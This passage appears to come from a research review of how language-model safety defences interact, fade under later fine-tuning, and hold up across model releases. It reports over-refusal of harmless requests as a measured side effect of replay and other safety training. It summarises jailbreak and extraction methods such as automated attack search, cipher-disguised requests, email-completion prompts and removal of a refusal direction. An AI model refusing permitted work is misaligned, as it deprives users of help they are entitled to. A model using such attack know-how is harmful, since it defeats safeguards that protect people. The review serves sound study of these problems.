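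A developer therefore can't infer a defence's side effects from its purpose, and those effects also depend on the model. DPO raised the score for divergence from human judgements about privacy by 28.3% on the smallest Llama model, but lowered it by 8.9% on the larger Llama model and 3.3% on Gemma. Fairness defences also raised privacy risks more often (14 of 17 comparisons) than privacy defences raised fairness risks (5 of 15).

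Meng and colleagues don't describe any correction for multiple tests. With 166 tests at the 5% level, about eight would come out significant by chance if no defence had side effects. They found 128 significant results, so the missing correction doesn't threaten the general finding, though it does matter for individual results near the threshold. The published tables show which results were significant but not their p-values, so readers can't apply a correction themselves.

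A larger problem is that the five runs use the same prompts and the same trained model, and differ only in the random choice of words. A significant result therefore shows that two particular models differ on a particular set of prompts. It doesn't show that the side effect would return if somebody trained the defence again. Several released models scored the same in every run to three decimal places, so the repeats added almost no information and even a small difference could pass as significant. One released safety model counts as a synergy because its email leakage fell from 51.6% to 50.0%.

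The over-refusal scores also look wrong for some models. In the published figures, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters refused about 80% of harmless requests but only 31% of harmful ones. After a fairness edit, it refused 96% of harmless requests and 9% of harmful ones. The software that detects refusals may have misread these models' answers, or the scale may be reversed. If the scale is reversed, correcting it would swap rises and falls in 21 of the 166 comparisons, but the 77.1% would stay the same.

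### What direct questions missed

Some side effects appeared only in tests that went beyond direct requests. The clearest case is a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, whose developers had used Safe Unlearning to make it forget harmful knowledge. The model refused every direct request for private information both before and after the defence, but Meng and colleagues' success rate at extracting email addresses rose from 33.8% before the defence to 54.1% after it.

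The extraction test uses emails from Enron, a defunct American energy company, which are public and common in training data. Each prompt gives the model the start of a sentence to finish, such as "the email address of [name] is". Some prompts first list other people's names with their real addresses. Safe Unlearning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and an unfinished sentence doesn't look like a request. This probably explains why the model kept refusing harmful requests while leakage grew.

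One test measures whether the model recognises a request it should decline, and the other measures whether it can produce a correct address. A model may guess an address from the pattern of the examples, so a higher score on the second test does not necessarily mean that it has memorised more. Either way, a team that had tested its patched model only with direct questions would have recorded no change in privacy.

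The same model's results on the fairness tests conflicted in the same way. The model still refused every stereotyped question, but the share of stereotyped statements it agreed with rose from 19.1% to 48.8%.

### Was the defence to blame?

Any further training can disturb a model, so a side effect may not be caused by the defence. To check this, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which another risk had risen and trained the original models on school maths problems instead. They used the same number of training steps, batch size and learning rate as in the defence training.

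The maths training lowered the other risk in two cases and raised it by less than the defence did in the other two, so the damage was not simply what any training of that size would have done. In the two cases where the risk rose, the maths training produced about 28% and 35% of the defence's effect, so further training of any kind may account for part of the harm. The four cases were chosen because the risk had risen after the defence was added, so they can't show how large that part usually is. General damage to the models probably doesn't explain the harm, because none of the 18 lost more than 2.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

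Meng and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. They suspected that a defence changes neurons that affect both risks in opposite directions. To find these neurons, they ranked neurons by their influence on a telltale word, such as "Sure" at the start of a reply to a harmful request. They kept those that ranked highly for both the targeted risk and the other one, and turned each up and down. If turning a neuron up lowered one risk and raised the other, they called it conflict-entangled. This is entanglement in Sculley and colleagues' sense, traced to individual neurons. Each of the seven cases they studied had 30 to 185 such neurons.

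They then repeated the training with the weights of these neurons fixed at their original values, a method they call Conflict-Aware Freezing. They trained the rest of the model as before, until the defence met its original target.

| Defence and model | Other risk | Defence | Maths training instead | Defence with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama 3.2 1B | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% | +12.9% |
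| Unbias, Llama 3.2 1B | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% | +23.2% |
| Unbias, Llama 3.1 8B | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% | +4.2% |
| Task Vector, Gemma 2 2B | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% | – |
| Unbias, Gemma 2 2B | Privacy agreement | +18.4% | – | −17.7% |
| NPO, Llama 3.1 8B | Bias recognition | +1.5% | – | 0.0% |

Unbias and Task Vector are fairness defences. In the five cases tested, freezing offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in risk. A figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence. On Gemma, for example, the privacy score started at 0.319, rose to 0.377 with the fairness defence and fell to 0.262 with freezing. The 100% offset is less impressive than it sounds because the original increase was less than one percentage point.

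The evidence that these neurons matter is fairly good. When Meng and colleagues reset the neurons' activity in a defended model to its original level, they reversed 21.5% to 94.8% of the increase in the telltale word's probability. Resetting the same number of similar but unrelated neurons did almost nothing in those cases. They report no such comparison for freezing, so freezing any 100 neurons might have helped a little.

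Freezing is also a patch for a side effect of another patch. Meng and colleagues report how freezing changed the targeted risk, the one other risk they wanted to repair, and the MMLU score. They don't report its effect on the remaining risks, any of which it could have raised. To use the method, a developer must also know in advance which side effect to look for.

### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

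An earlier theory offers a more general reason for side effects. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed research on models that sort data into classes, and conjectured that overfitting and memorisation underlie these interactions. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single training record, and they measure it as

P(correct label, trained with the record) − P(correct label, trained without it).

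A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it has seen it.

In adversarial training, for example, a developer trains an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it, so that such alterations stop working. The training also widens the difference between how the classifier responds to pictures it was trained on and how it responds to new ones. This difference makes it easier to carry out membership inference, a privacy attack that works out whether somebody's record was in the training data.

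Duddu and colleagues break the two causes down into factors, such as the size of the training set and the capacity of the model. They note whether each defence and each risk goes up or down with each factor. If a defence and a risk both go up with the same factor, the defence should make the risk worse. But different factors can imply opposite effects. Adversarial training also moves most training records further from the boundary between classes, which should make membership inference harder, yet the attack becomes easier overall. The framework is therefore more useful for choosing which interactions to test than for predicting the results. It led them to two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both.

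The theory fits some language model results better than others. Memorisation could plausibly explain leaked email addresses. It less obviously explains why forgetting private data would make a model refuse fewer harmful instructions, and shared neurons seem a more natural explanation for that result.

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, present a software library for measuring such interactions. None of the 11 existing libraries they surveyed could test how a defence affects risks of a different kind. Amulet covers eight risks:

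- altered inputs that fool the model
- poisoned training data
- theft of the model
- membership inference
- inference of a person's hidden attributes, such as race
- reconstruction of training data
- inference of statistical properties of the training data
- discrimination between groups

With Amulet, a user can apply a defence from one category and run an attack from another through the same interface. Its measures include accuracy under attack, the success rate of membership inference at a 1% false-alarm rate, and gaps in error rates between groups. Waheed and colleagues built Amulet mainly for image and tabular data, then extended it to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that classifies text. Its eight risks don't include jailbreaks or over-refusal, so the developer of a chat assistant would have to add those tests.

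### Predicting whether two defences conflict

A developer with several defences also needs to know whether they will weaken one another. Testing every combination takes a lot of compute, so *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes Def\Con, a short procedure that predicts, without any training, whether two defences applied in a given order will conflict.

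1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If they act at different stages, go to step 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, predict a conflict, because it will overwrite the earlier one. If it changes only particular records or predictions, or nothing at all, predict no conflict. Either way, stop here.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness in the model? If not, predict no conflict and stop.
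4. Does the later defence remove that weakness? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict none.

A watermark shows why step 3 is needed. To prove ownership of a model, a developer can add a small white patch to some training images and give them all the same wrong label. The model learns to give that label whenever the patch appears, and an independently trained model would not. Attackers plant backdoors the same way, so a defence against backdoors destroys the watermark. When Duddu and colleagues tested this on pictures of clothing, the watermark worked 99.9% of the time on its own and 10.2% after the backdoor defence, about the same as in a model with no watermark.

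Def\Con was right about seven of eight pairs from earlier studies, but Duddu and colleagues had used earlier studies to refine it. Their experiments on 30 new pairs are a fairer test. Def\Con was right about 27 of these, but 22 of the pairs were compatible, so a rule that approved every pair would have been right about 22. Averaging Def\Con's accuracy on compatible pairs with its accuracy on conflicting pairs gives 81%, or 86% after the team adjusted the defences' settings. The simpler rule that defences are compatible only if they act at different stages scored 36%.

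Def\Con made three mistakes, all in the dangerous direction, by approving three of the eight pairs of defences that conflicted. Adjusting the settings resolved one of these conflicts but not the other two. In one of the remaining pairs, the developer trains a classifier to resist altered images, then prunes it, removing some of its parameters to get rid of backdoors. Accuracy on altered pictures of clothing fell from 76.6% to 46.0%, and on altered pictures of faces from 37.4% to zero. Duddu and colleagues suspect that some of the same parameters served both purposes. Def\Con cannot detect this because it checks what each defence relies on, not where in the model its effects are stored. Meng and colleagues' search for shared neurons addresses that gap, but it requires access to the weights and much more computing.

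### Three or more defences

For larger combinations, Def\Con checks the defences in pairs. If several act at the same stage, it tries them in different orders and discards any order in which one defence conflicts with the next. It then treats the surviving sequence as a single defence and compares it with the defences at the next stage. It rejects the combination if it finds any conflict.

Duddu and colleagues argue that testing defences in pairs is sufficient. That follows if defences conflict only by overwriting one another or by removing a weakness that another needs, but small losses can also add up. Suppose a model refuses a jailbreak as long as an internal score stays above 0.5, and the score starts at 0.9. Three later rounds of training, each for a different purpose, lower it by 0.15 each. Any two rounds leave it at 0.6, so every pair passes the test. All three lower it to 0.45, and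 the jailbreak works. The defences need not interact in any unusual way for this to happen, because each one reduces the margin above the threshold.

The experiments barely test for three-way effects. Duddu and colleagues tried six combinations of three defences, all of which Def\Con had predicted would work, and report that they did. They leave a full test of larger combinations to later work. One result does look like a three-way effect. A tool that explains a classifier's predictions had an average error of 0.12 on pictures of clothing when used alone, 0.22 with adversarial training, 0.11 with a watermark in the model's outputs, and 0.96 with both. The 0.96 may be a misprint, since the error did not rise on pictures of faces, and the published results for two other combinations contain the same four numbers on clothing even though the defences differ.

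The experiments also leave out ten pairs in which both defences act during training. Def\Con predicts that all ten pairs will conflict because the later training will overwrite the earlier training, but this prediction remains untested. A developer who retrains an assistant after each incident is in a similar position.

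## Experiments that add safety fixes one after another

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated training weakens earlier fixes. They applied fixes for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests one after another, then measured the first fix again. The last fix worked almost perfectly, but by then the model had lost most of the benefit of the first.

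### How a learned patch works

Software companies release small patches between major versions, and Arif and colleagues wanted an equivalent for language models. A model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers before processing it. Their patch is a prefix of 50 such lists, matching no real words, that goes in front of every prompt. Training adjusts only these numbers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the patch adds 0.003% to the parameter count and takes up 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the model. A customer can remove it at any time.

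The method needs a safer model to imitate:

1. Start the prefix from a written instruction, such as one to generate safe responses.
2. Collect the safer model's replies to a set of prompts, and train the prefix until the flawed model tends to reply in the same way.
3. Pair each safe reply with the flawed model's own reply, and discard pairs that differ little or whose "safe" reply is still unsafe. Then train the prefix with DPO to favour the safe replies.

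Imitation alone left toxicity close to its original level, and DPO alone damaged the writing.

Each patch worked well on its own. The toxicity patch reduced Llama 2's toxic rate from 99.2% to 12.5%. This rate is the share of prompts for which Perspective, an automatic scoring service, rates at least one of 25 replies as toxic. In a separate run, the toxicity patch lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.6 percentage points. The bias patch reduced the share of sentences with gendered words from 29% to 1%.

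The patch against harmful requests cut the attack success rate from about 70% to zero on three other models. This result needs some caution because some of the fluency scores in the published table may be copies. Each patched model has the same score, to four decimal places, as the safer model it imitated, although the sample replies differ slightly.

### Three fixes in a row

Arif and colleagues then combined the patches on Llama 2 in three ways:

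- **Sequential:** train one 50-token prefix on each risk in turn.
- **Stacked:** freeze each finished prefix and train another to go beside it, so that three fixes take up 150 tokens.
- **Merged:** train a separate prefix for each risk and average their numbers.

| Patches on Llama 2 | Toxic rate | Sentences with gendered words | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% | 10% |
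| Toxicity only | 43% | 70% | – |
| Toxicity and bias, sequential | 58% | 3% | – |
| Toxicity and bias, stacked | 83% | 15% | – |
| Toxicity and bias, merged | 100% | 60% | – |
| All three, sequential | 85% | 18% | 94% |
| All three, stacked | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| All three, merged | 99% | 56% | 8% |

They measured forgetting as

F = (risk after the later fixes) − (risk right after its own fix).

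For toxicity, F is 85 − 43 = 42 percentage points with sequential training and 93 − 43 = 50 with stacking. The toxicity patch had lowered the rate by 57 points, so the two later fixes cancelled 74% of the gain with sequential training and 88% with stacking. The bias fix alone had cancelled 26% and 70%, respectively. Such losses are one sign of maintenance debt.

The stacked result is more surprising than the sequential one. Sequential training changes the numbers in the prefix, so it can overwrite what the prefix did before. Stacking leaves the toxicity prefix unchanged, yet the prefix nearly stopped working when the model processed it together with two others. A developer therefore can't confirm that an old patch still works by checking that it is still installed.

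Merging did worst. The merged patch refused slightly fewer harmful requests than the unpatched model, though the difference was only one or two out of 77 test requests. The paper concludes that developers can cover several risks by joining specialist patches end to end, but this is hard to reconcile with its own figures for stacking.

A safety score needs a quality check beside it, because a model can avoid toxic output by producing repetitive text that is of little use. The bias patch alone reduced the toxic rate to zero, but it also made the text much more repetitive. In samples from another model, Vicuna, the patched model completed sentences about a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting with the same words, describing both as "very social and outgoing".

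The toxic rate may also make the forgetting look more complete than it was. If every reply had the same independent chance of being toxic, a rate of 43% over 25 replies would mean that about 2% of individual replies were toxic, and a rate of 85% would mean about 7%, so most replies could still be harmless. But the average score of each prompt's most toxic reply, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, shows similar forgetting. It was 0.84 without a patch, 0.41 with the toxicity patch and 0.71 after all three fixes in sequence, so 70% of the patch's improvement was lost.

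The experiment's narrow scope is a more serious weakness. It used one model, released in 2023, and always fixed toxicity first and harmful requests last. Training a model to refuse may damage a toxicity fix at any point in the sequence, in which case the type of fix matters more than the number. The toxicity fix was also much weaker here (43%) than in the single-risk test (12.5%), and a weak fix may be easier to undo. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

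Stacking also slows the model down. One prefix adds 2.5% to the running time, and the delay grows in proportion to the prefix's length. Three stacked prefixes would add about 7.5%, and twenty would add about 50%.

### Repeating old examples

An obvious way to prevent forgetting is replay, or mixing old safety examples into later training. Arif and colleagues tried it in their two-risk experiment by drawing half of the examples from the toxicity data while they trained the prefix on bias. Replay helped with bias and fluency, but it did almost nothing to preserve the earlier toxicity fix. The toxic rate was 58% with or without it.

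Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested replay more thoroughly. They trained two assistants, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on three ordinary tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. None of these tasks is a safety fix, so the experiment tests whether existing safeguards survive later changes in general. They measured the attack success rate on 240 plainly harmful requests, and another model judged the responses.

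Without replay, safety got worse in all six possible task orders. Mistral's average attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%.

In the published results, later rounds did less damage on average than earlier ones. On Llama, the first task raised the rate by 17.4 percentage points, the second by 6.6 and the third by 3.8. On Mistral, the changes were +12.2, +6.5 and −2.1. This counts against a simple theory that each change is riskier than the last, although a model that has already lost some of its safeguards has less left to lose. Science questions were an exception on Llama, raising the rate by 4.6 points when they came first and by 12.9 and 21.7 points in the two orders where they came last.

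Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then added 500 replay examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. The 500 consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They compared using these examples for answer training, for distillation, for both and for neither. In answer training, the model learns to produce the written answers. In distillation, it learns to match the original model's scores for each possible next word, so that it keeps behaving as it did before.

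| Model and method | Attack success rate | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, answer training | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
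| Llama, answer training | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

These figures are averages over three of the six orders. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard contain harmless requests that look dangerous, so over-refusal rates on them are higher than ordinary users would experience.

Answer training almost eliminated harmful answers, but it made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harder harmless requests. False refusals can therefore build up inside a single model, even without separate filters whose errors add up. Distillation kept the models close to their original behavior. This preserved Llama's low attack success rate, but also its tendency to refuse harmless requests and Mistral's tendency to answer harmful ones.

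A developer who tested only the new tasks would have noticed none of this. Mistral's final code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 to 15 points and attack success rose by 1 to 6 points, but they tried this only on Mistral and in only two orders.

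Replay can also replace a safeguard while appearing to preserve it. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activity, a pattern that researchers can locate and remove. Removing it eliminated 71% of Llama's refusals after distillation, but only 6% after answer training. The answer-trained model still refused harmful requests, but apparently by different means. Another safety layer that monitored the old pattern as an undeclared consumer might therefore fail, even though the model was refusing more than before. Nobody tested such a layer here.

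### Why stock refusals fade

How a developer words a fix may affect how long it lasts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) examine the stock refusal, a short apology that a model gives to almost any harmful request. When they gave the assistant version of Llama 3 1,000 harmful instructions, half of its replies began "I cannot provide information". They suggest that later training can easily erase such replies because they have little connection to the request or to the way the model normally writes. Consistent with this explanation, a model learned a fixed refusal within about 100 training steps, roughly as fast as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence.

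In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took three models that had no safety training and trained each on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. For the harmful instructions, some versions learned fixed refusals and others learned replies that explained what was wrong with the particular request. The researchers then trained every version on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply before and after this further training.

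| Model | Fixed refusals | Rise | Explanations | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 38 points | 35.1% → 60.6% | 26 points |
| Mistral, 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 63 points | 10.5% → 70.1% | 60 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 26 points | 28.8% → 58.7% | 30 points |

The models trained on explanations ended up safer in all three cases, but they also started safer. Llama was the only model where explanations led to clearly less forgetting than fixed refusals. The difference was small on Mistral, and on Qwen the model trained on explanations forgot more. The results are therefore good evidence that explanations work better as a fix, but weaker evidence that the fix lasts longer. The improvement doesn't seem to come from refusing more, because over-refusal on XSTest was similar for both kinds of training.

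Zhang and colleagues also measured how unlikely each model's safety replies were under the original model. Less likely replies tended to go with more forgetting, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67 within each setting, but the correlation fell to 0.28 when they pooled all the results. They don't claim that unlikely wording causes the forgetting, and the replies also differ in length, variety and content.

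Another of their results shows that a near-perfect test score at release is a poor guide to how well a safety fix will survive the next round of training. After safety training with DPO on standard data, an assistant version of Mistral gave harmful replies to only 0.06% of the test requests. After further training on 10,000 harmless instructions, the figure was 75.4%. With replies chosen to sound more natural, it was still 71.3%.

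### Fixes that reach beyond the original failure

A well-made patch can block many attacks at once. If each patch stopped only the failure that prompted it, the number of patches would have to grow with the number of attacks, and the case against patching would be stronger. Unpatched filters do struggle with unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% when the prompts were disguised with each of three techniques that were not in its training.

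*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence against six jailbreak strategies, starting from one successful example of each. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful goals, and the researchers trained an input classifier on these together with harmless queries. Averaged over three assistants, the retrained classifier reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on variants it had not been trained on. For example, one training attack hid requests in a Caesar cipher or in number codes for letters, and the corresponding test used Morse code.

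The type of patch made a large difference. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples, and these worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the variants. The cleaning shop's block on "food flavouring" has the same weakness.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries, but the true increase may be larger, because the test queries came from the same public collection as the harmless training examples. The classifier also learned all six strategies together, so the experiment shows how much a single patch can cover but not whether learning a seventh strategy later would have weakened what it learned about the first six.

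A patch can also work on more than one model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) extracts a pattern associated with safe behaviour from an original assistant and, without new training, adds it as a small, removable change to the weights of versions that other people have trained further. On small Llama models, the further training had lowered safety scores by an average of 4.9 points, and the patch raised them by 8.5, with little change in over-refusal or general knowledge. On small Qwen models, the patch also improved safety, but over-refusal and general ability worsened more. Where the method works, a developer can reapply a fix after each change to the model instead of trying to make the fix survive the change.

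The nearest thing to a long series of patches in real use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of updates to the company's safety classifier, each starting from the version then in service. Three rounds dealt with new ways of disguising harmful requests, such as writing them in classical Chinese, and three with new kinds of harmful content, such as help with gambling. In each round, AI agents wrote about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For gambling, the harmless half included advice against it, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to block the whole topic.

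According to Ming and colleagues, the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps in two months without losing its general screening ability. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These are the company's figures for its own product, but they show that a classifier can keep improving through six updates in a row.

But six rounds are too few to rule out a growing burden. Suppose the update times rose steadily from 16 hours for the first to 24 for the sixth. Each update would then take 1.6 hours longer than the last, and the fifty-first would take 96 hours, longer than the manual process it replaced. If the times varied without a trend, the fifty-first would take no longer than the sixth.

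## Measurements of safety across model releases

Sangfor updated one classifier in small steps. A new model release is a much larger change, since the developer may replace the weights, the training data and the refusal rules at once. If protections survive such changes, fixed jailbreaks should stay fixed, and each model should be at least as hard to attack as the one before. Several outside research groups have checked for this pattern by running the same tests on successive models. Their results vary with the model family, the type of harm and the definition of a successful attack.

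### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested one model from each generation of Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models. Mitra ran the models directly, so the results describe the models without any filters a company might add.

For each model, an automated search started from 400 harmful requests and varied them over 200 rounds, keeping the variants that worked best. Another language model judged the responses. An attack succeeded if the tested model did not refuse and its response was harmful. The success rate is the share of attacks in the final collection that succeeded. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different random seeds.

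| Model | Parameters | Attack success after search | Original requests, no search | Cybercrime | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 5.2% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 5.2% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 11.3% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2, the model it replaced. All three of its runs (32.9% to 35.2%) were higher than every run on Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) and Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). But six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and two of those separate the groups completely. Chance alone would therefore produce such a result one time in ten, and no outcome with three runs per model could have reached the usual 5% threshold. Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The original requests also worked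 best on Gemma 3, which provides some independent support.

Gemma 4 was the safest model overall, but the rate of harmful answers to misinformation attacks rose from 7.4% for Gemma 1 to about half for Gemma 4. The Gemma 4 figure is uncertain because it varied widely between runs and depends on the judge. A larger model rechecked 46 responses that the first judge had labelled harmful and also labelled 34 of them harmful, including six of the nine about misinformation.

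Mitra also replayed each model's collection of attacks on the other three models, and between 1.4% and 7.9% of the replayed attacks succeeded. These percentages include all the replayed attacks, most of which had failed on the model they were developed against, so they don't measure how many successful attacks carried over. For example, 33.7% of the attacks developed against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 3, and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% (2.4 divided by 33.7) of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

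The old attacks rarely worked on later models, more likely because the search fits each attack to the peculiarities of one model than because Google had patched them. Attacks developed against later models also rarely worked on Gemma 1, and Google can't have patched Gemma 1 against attacks on models that did not yet exist. On Gemma 3, replayed attacks succeeded less often (4.5% to 6.7%) than the original requests did (11.3%), although the two sets contain different mixes of harm. Testing whether patches survive would require replaying the specific jailbreaks that Google had fixed, and outsiders don't have that list.

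### Refusals and safe answers in eight multimodal models

A model can avoid harm by refusing a request or by answering it safely, and an attack success rate doesn't distinguish the two. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had people record refusals separately from safe answers. They studied multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half with an image, and the researchers sent them all to two generations of models from each of four developers.

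Raters scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) and gave 82,256 scores in total. When they gave a 1, they also marked whether the response was a stock refusal. The percentages below come from the published rating counts.

| Older → newer model | Stock refusal | Harmless answer | At least mildly harmful | At least moderately harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 63% → under 1% | 18% → 73% | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% |
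| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 13% → 1% | 76% → 79% | 11% → 19% | 6% → 8% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 2% → 1% | 36% → 44% | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31% → 40% | 30% → 26% | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that the GPT and Claude models became easier to attack, while Pixtral and Qwen improved modestly. Their attack success rates closely match the column for at least mild harm. The conclusion for GPT depends on counting mildly harmful answers, because GPT-5 gave more of these than GPT-4o but fewer that were moderately harmful or worse. The share of extremely harmful ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. GPT-5 also almost stopped giving stock refusals and mostly answered harmlessly instead. A developer might well regard that as an improvement. The rise in Claude's attack success rate is more robust because it appears at both thresholds.

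GPT-4o refused almost five times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5 and still produced more harmful answers, so the counts don't support the paper's claim that Claude's low scores are due to frequent refusals.

The success rate of attacks on GPT rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% on text-only prompts, so testing with text alone would have missed the increase. As with the Mistral model that leaked email addresses, the result depended on how the tester prompted the model.

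The raters may also account for some of the change. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, and the analysis counts 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the second group was quicker to call an answer mildly harmful, the newer models would look worse even if they weren't. A stricter second group can't explain all the changes, since Pixtral and Qwen scored better with it. Having the second group rate a sample of the older responses would have shown whether the two groups applied different standards.

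The paper's text and tables also give different rates for the older models. GPT and Claude get worse on both sets of figures, but Qwen barely changes on those in the text.

A more recent Claude release may also be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a report from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found success rates of 2.72% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1 on matched tests. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, and so claims only that the rate rose, not by how much.

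### Evidence that newer models are safer

In a more favourable result, *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success rates generally fell as models got newer, most clearly within a family. It tested 11 published attack methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. An attack counted as successful only if the response showed an understanding of the harmful request and answered it completely. The automated judge used for this experiment agreed with human labels on about 95% of 330 responses.

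The strict definition explains part of the disagreement with Ford and colleagues, whose figures for GPT also improve once mild harm no longer counts. The choice of attacks also matters. Developers can train against published attacks, and they have had more time to do so for newer models, whereas Mitra searched each model for new weaknesses. Success rates can therefore fall for known attacks while rising under a fresh search. The fall suggests that protection against known failures tends to last or that developers renew it, and the rise suggests that a new model can have gaps of its own.

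Huang and colleagues note that a smaller model can look safer because it fails to follow a complicated prompt and produces nothing useful. If newer models are also more capable, their safeguards may have improved more than the attack success rates show. The same effect may explain some of the rise in attack success from Gemma 2 to the larger Gemma 3, although Gemma 4 is even larger and was the hardest to attack.

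In an earlier and broader survey, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models with the PandaGuard framework and found that safety did not consistently improve with release date. Newer models varied more than older ones, and some Qwen3 models did worse than their Qwen2.5 predecessors. The survey compares many developers at once, so it doesn't contradict a downward trend within the Llama and GPT families, but it is a reason not to assume that the trend is general.

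Attack success rates from different studies can't be combined to track safety across releases. Shen and colleagues report a rate below 3% for GPT-4o without added defences, while Ford and colleagues report 19% for the same model. The prompts differed, and Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the response received the judge's highest score. Comparing an older model's rate from the first study with a newer model's rate from the second could therefore show a large regression that didn't happen.

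### What first-to-last comparisons miss

Two releases are also too few to establish a trend. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) examined a different kind of safety, whether models write secure code. The study tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases in each. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, and automated tests checked whether each program worked and whether it resisted a specific attack.

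One of their measures is the expected share of tasks for which 50 attempts would include at least one working program but no secure one. This share rose at the middle release in three model families, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen, 4.2 for Z.ai and 3.6 for Moonshot. All three had recovered by the newest release. Z.ai's figure fell by 11.9 points after the middle release, ending 7.7 points lower than at the first. Comparing only Z.ai's first and last releases would miss the rise in between. By this measure, a developer who had upgraded to the middle release would have adopted the least secure of the three releases.

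The Gemma results follow the same pattern. Attack success fell from 21.3% for Gemma 1 to 12.3% for Gemma 4, with a temporary regression at Gemma 3. Ford and colleagues tested only two models per developer, so they could not have detected a regression of this kind.

Averages over many weaknesses can hide losses too. OpenAI's flagship models narrowed the gap for a single attempt from 0.30 to 0.13 over three releases. But its newest models sometimes wrote code that read past the end of a block of memory, which GPT-4o never did in its working programs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated a weakness in which a program runs a user's input as code, but it returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro. de Moura and colleagues warn that several weaknesses were measured on only one or two tasks, so each such case shows only how the model did on those tasks.

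These are also ordinary coding requests, not attempts to get past a refusal. The results show that a model can lose a safe behavior between releases, but not that jailbreak protections behave the same way. The middle releases were often the worst and the newest ones recovered, which doesn't fit a simple theory in which accumulated patches make every release more fragile than the last.

### Why the causes remain unknown

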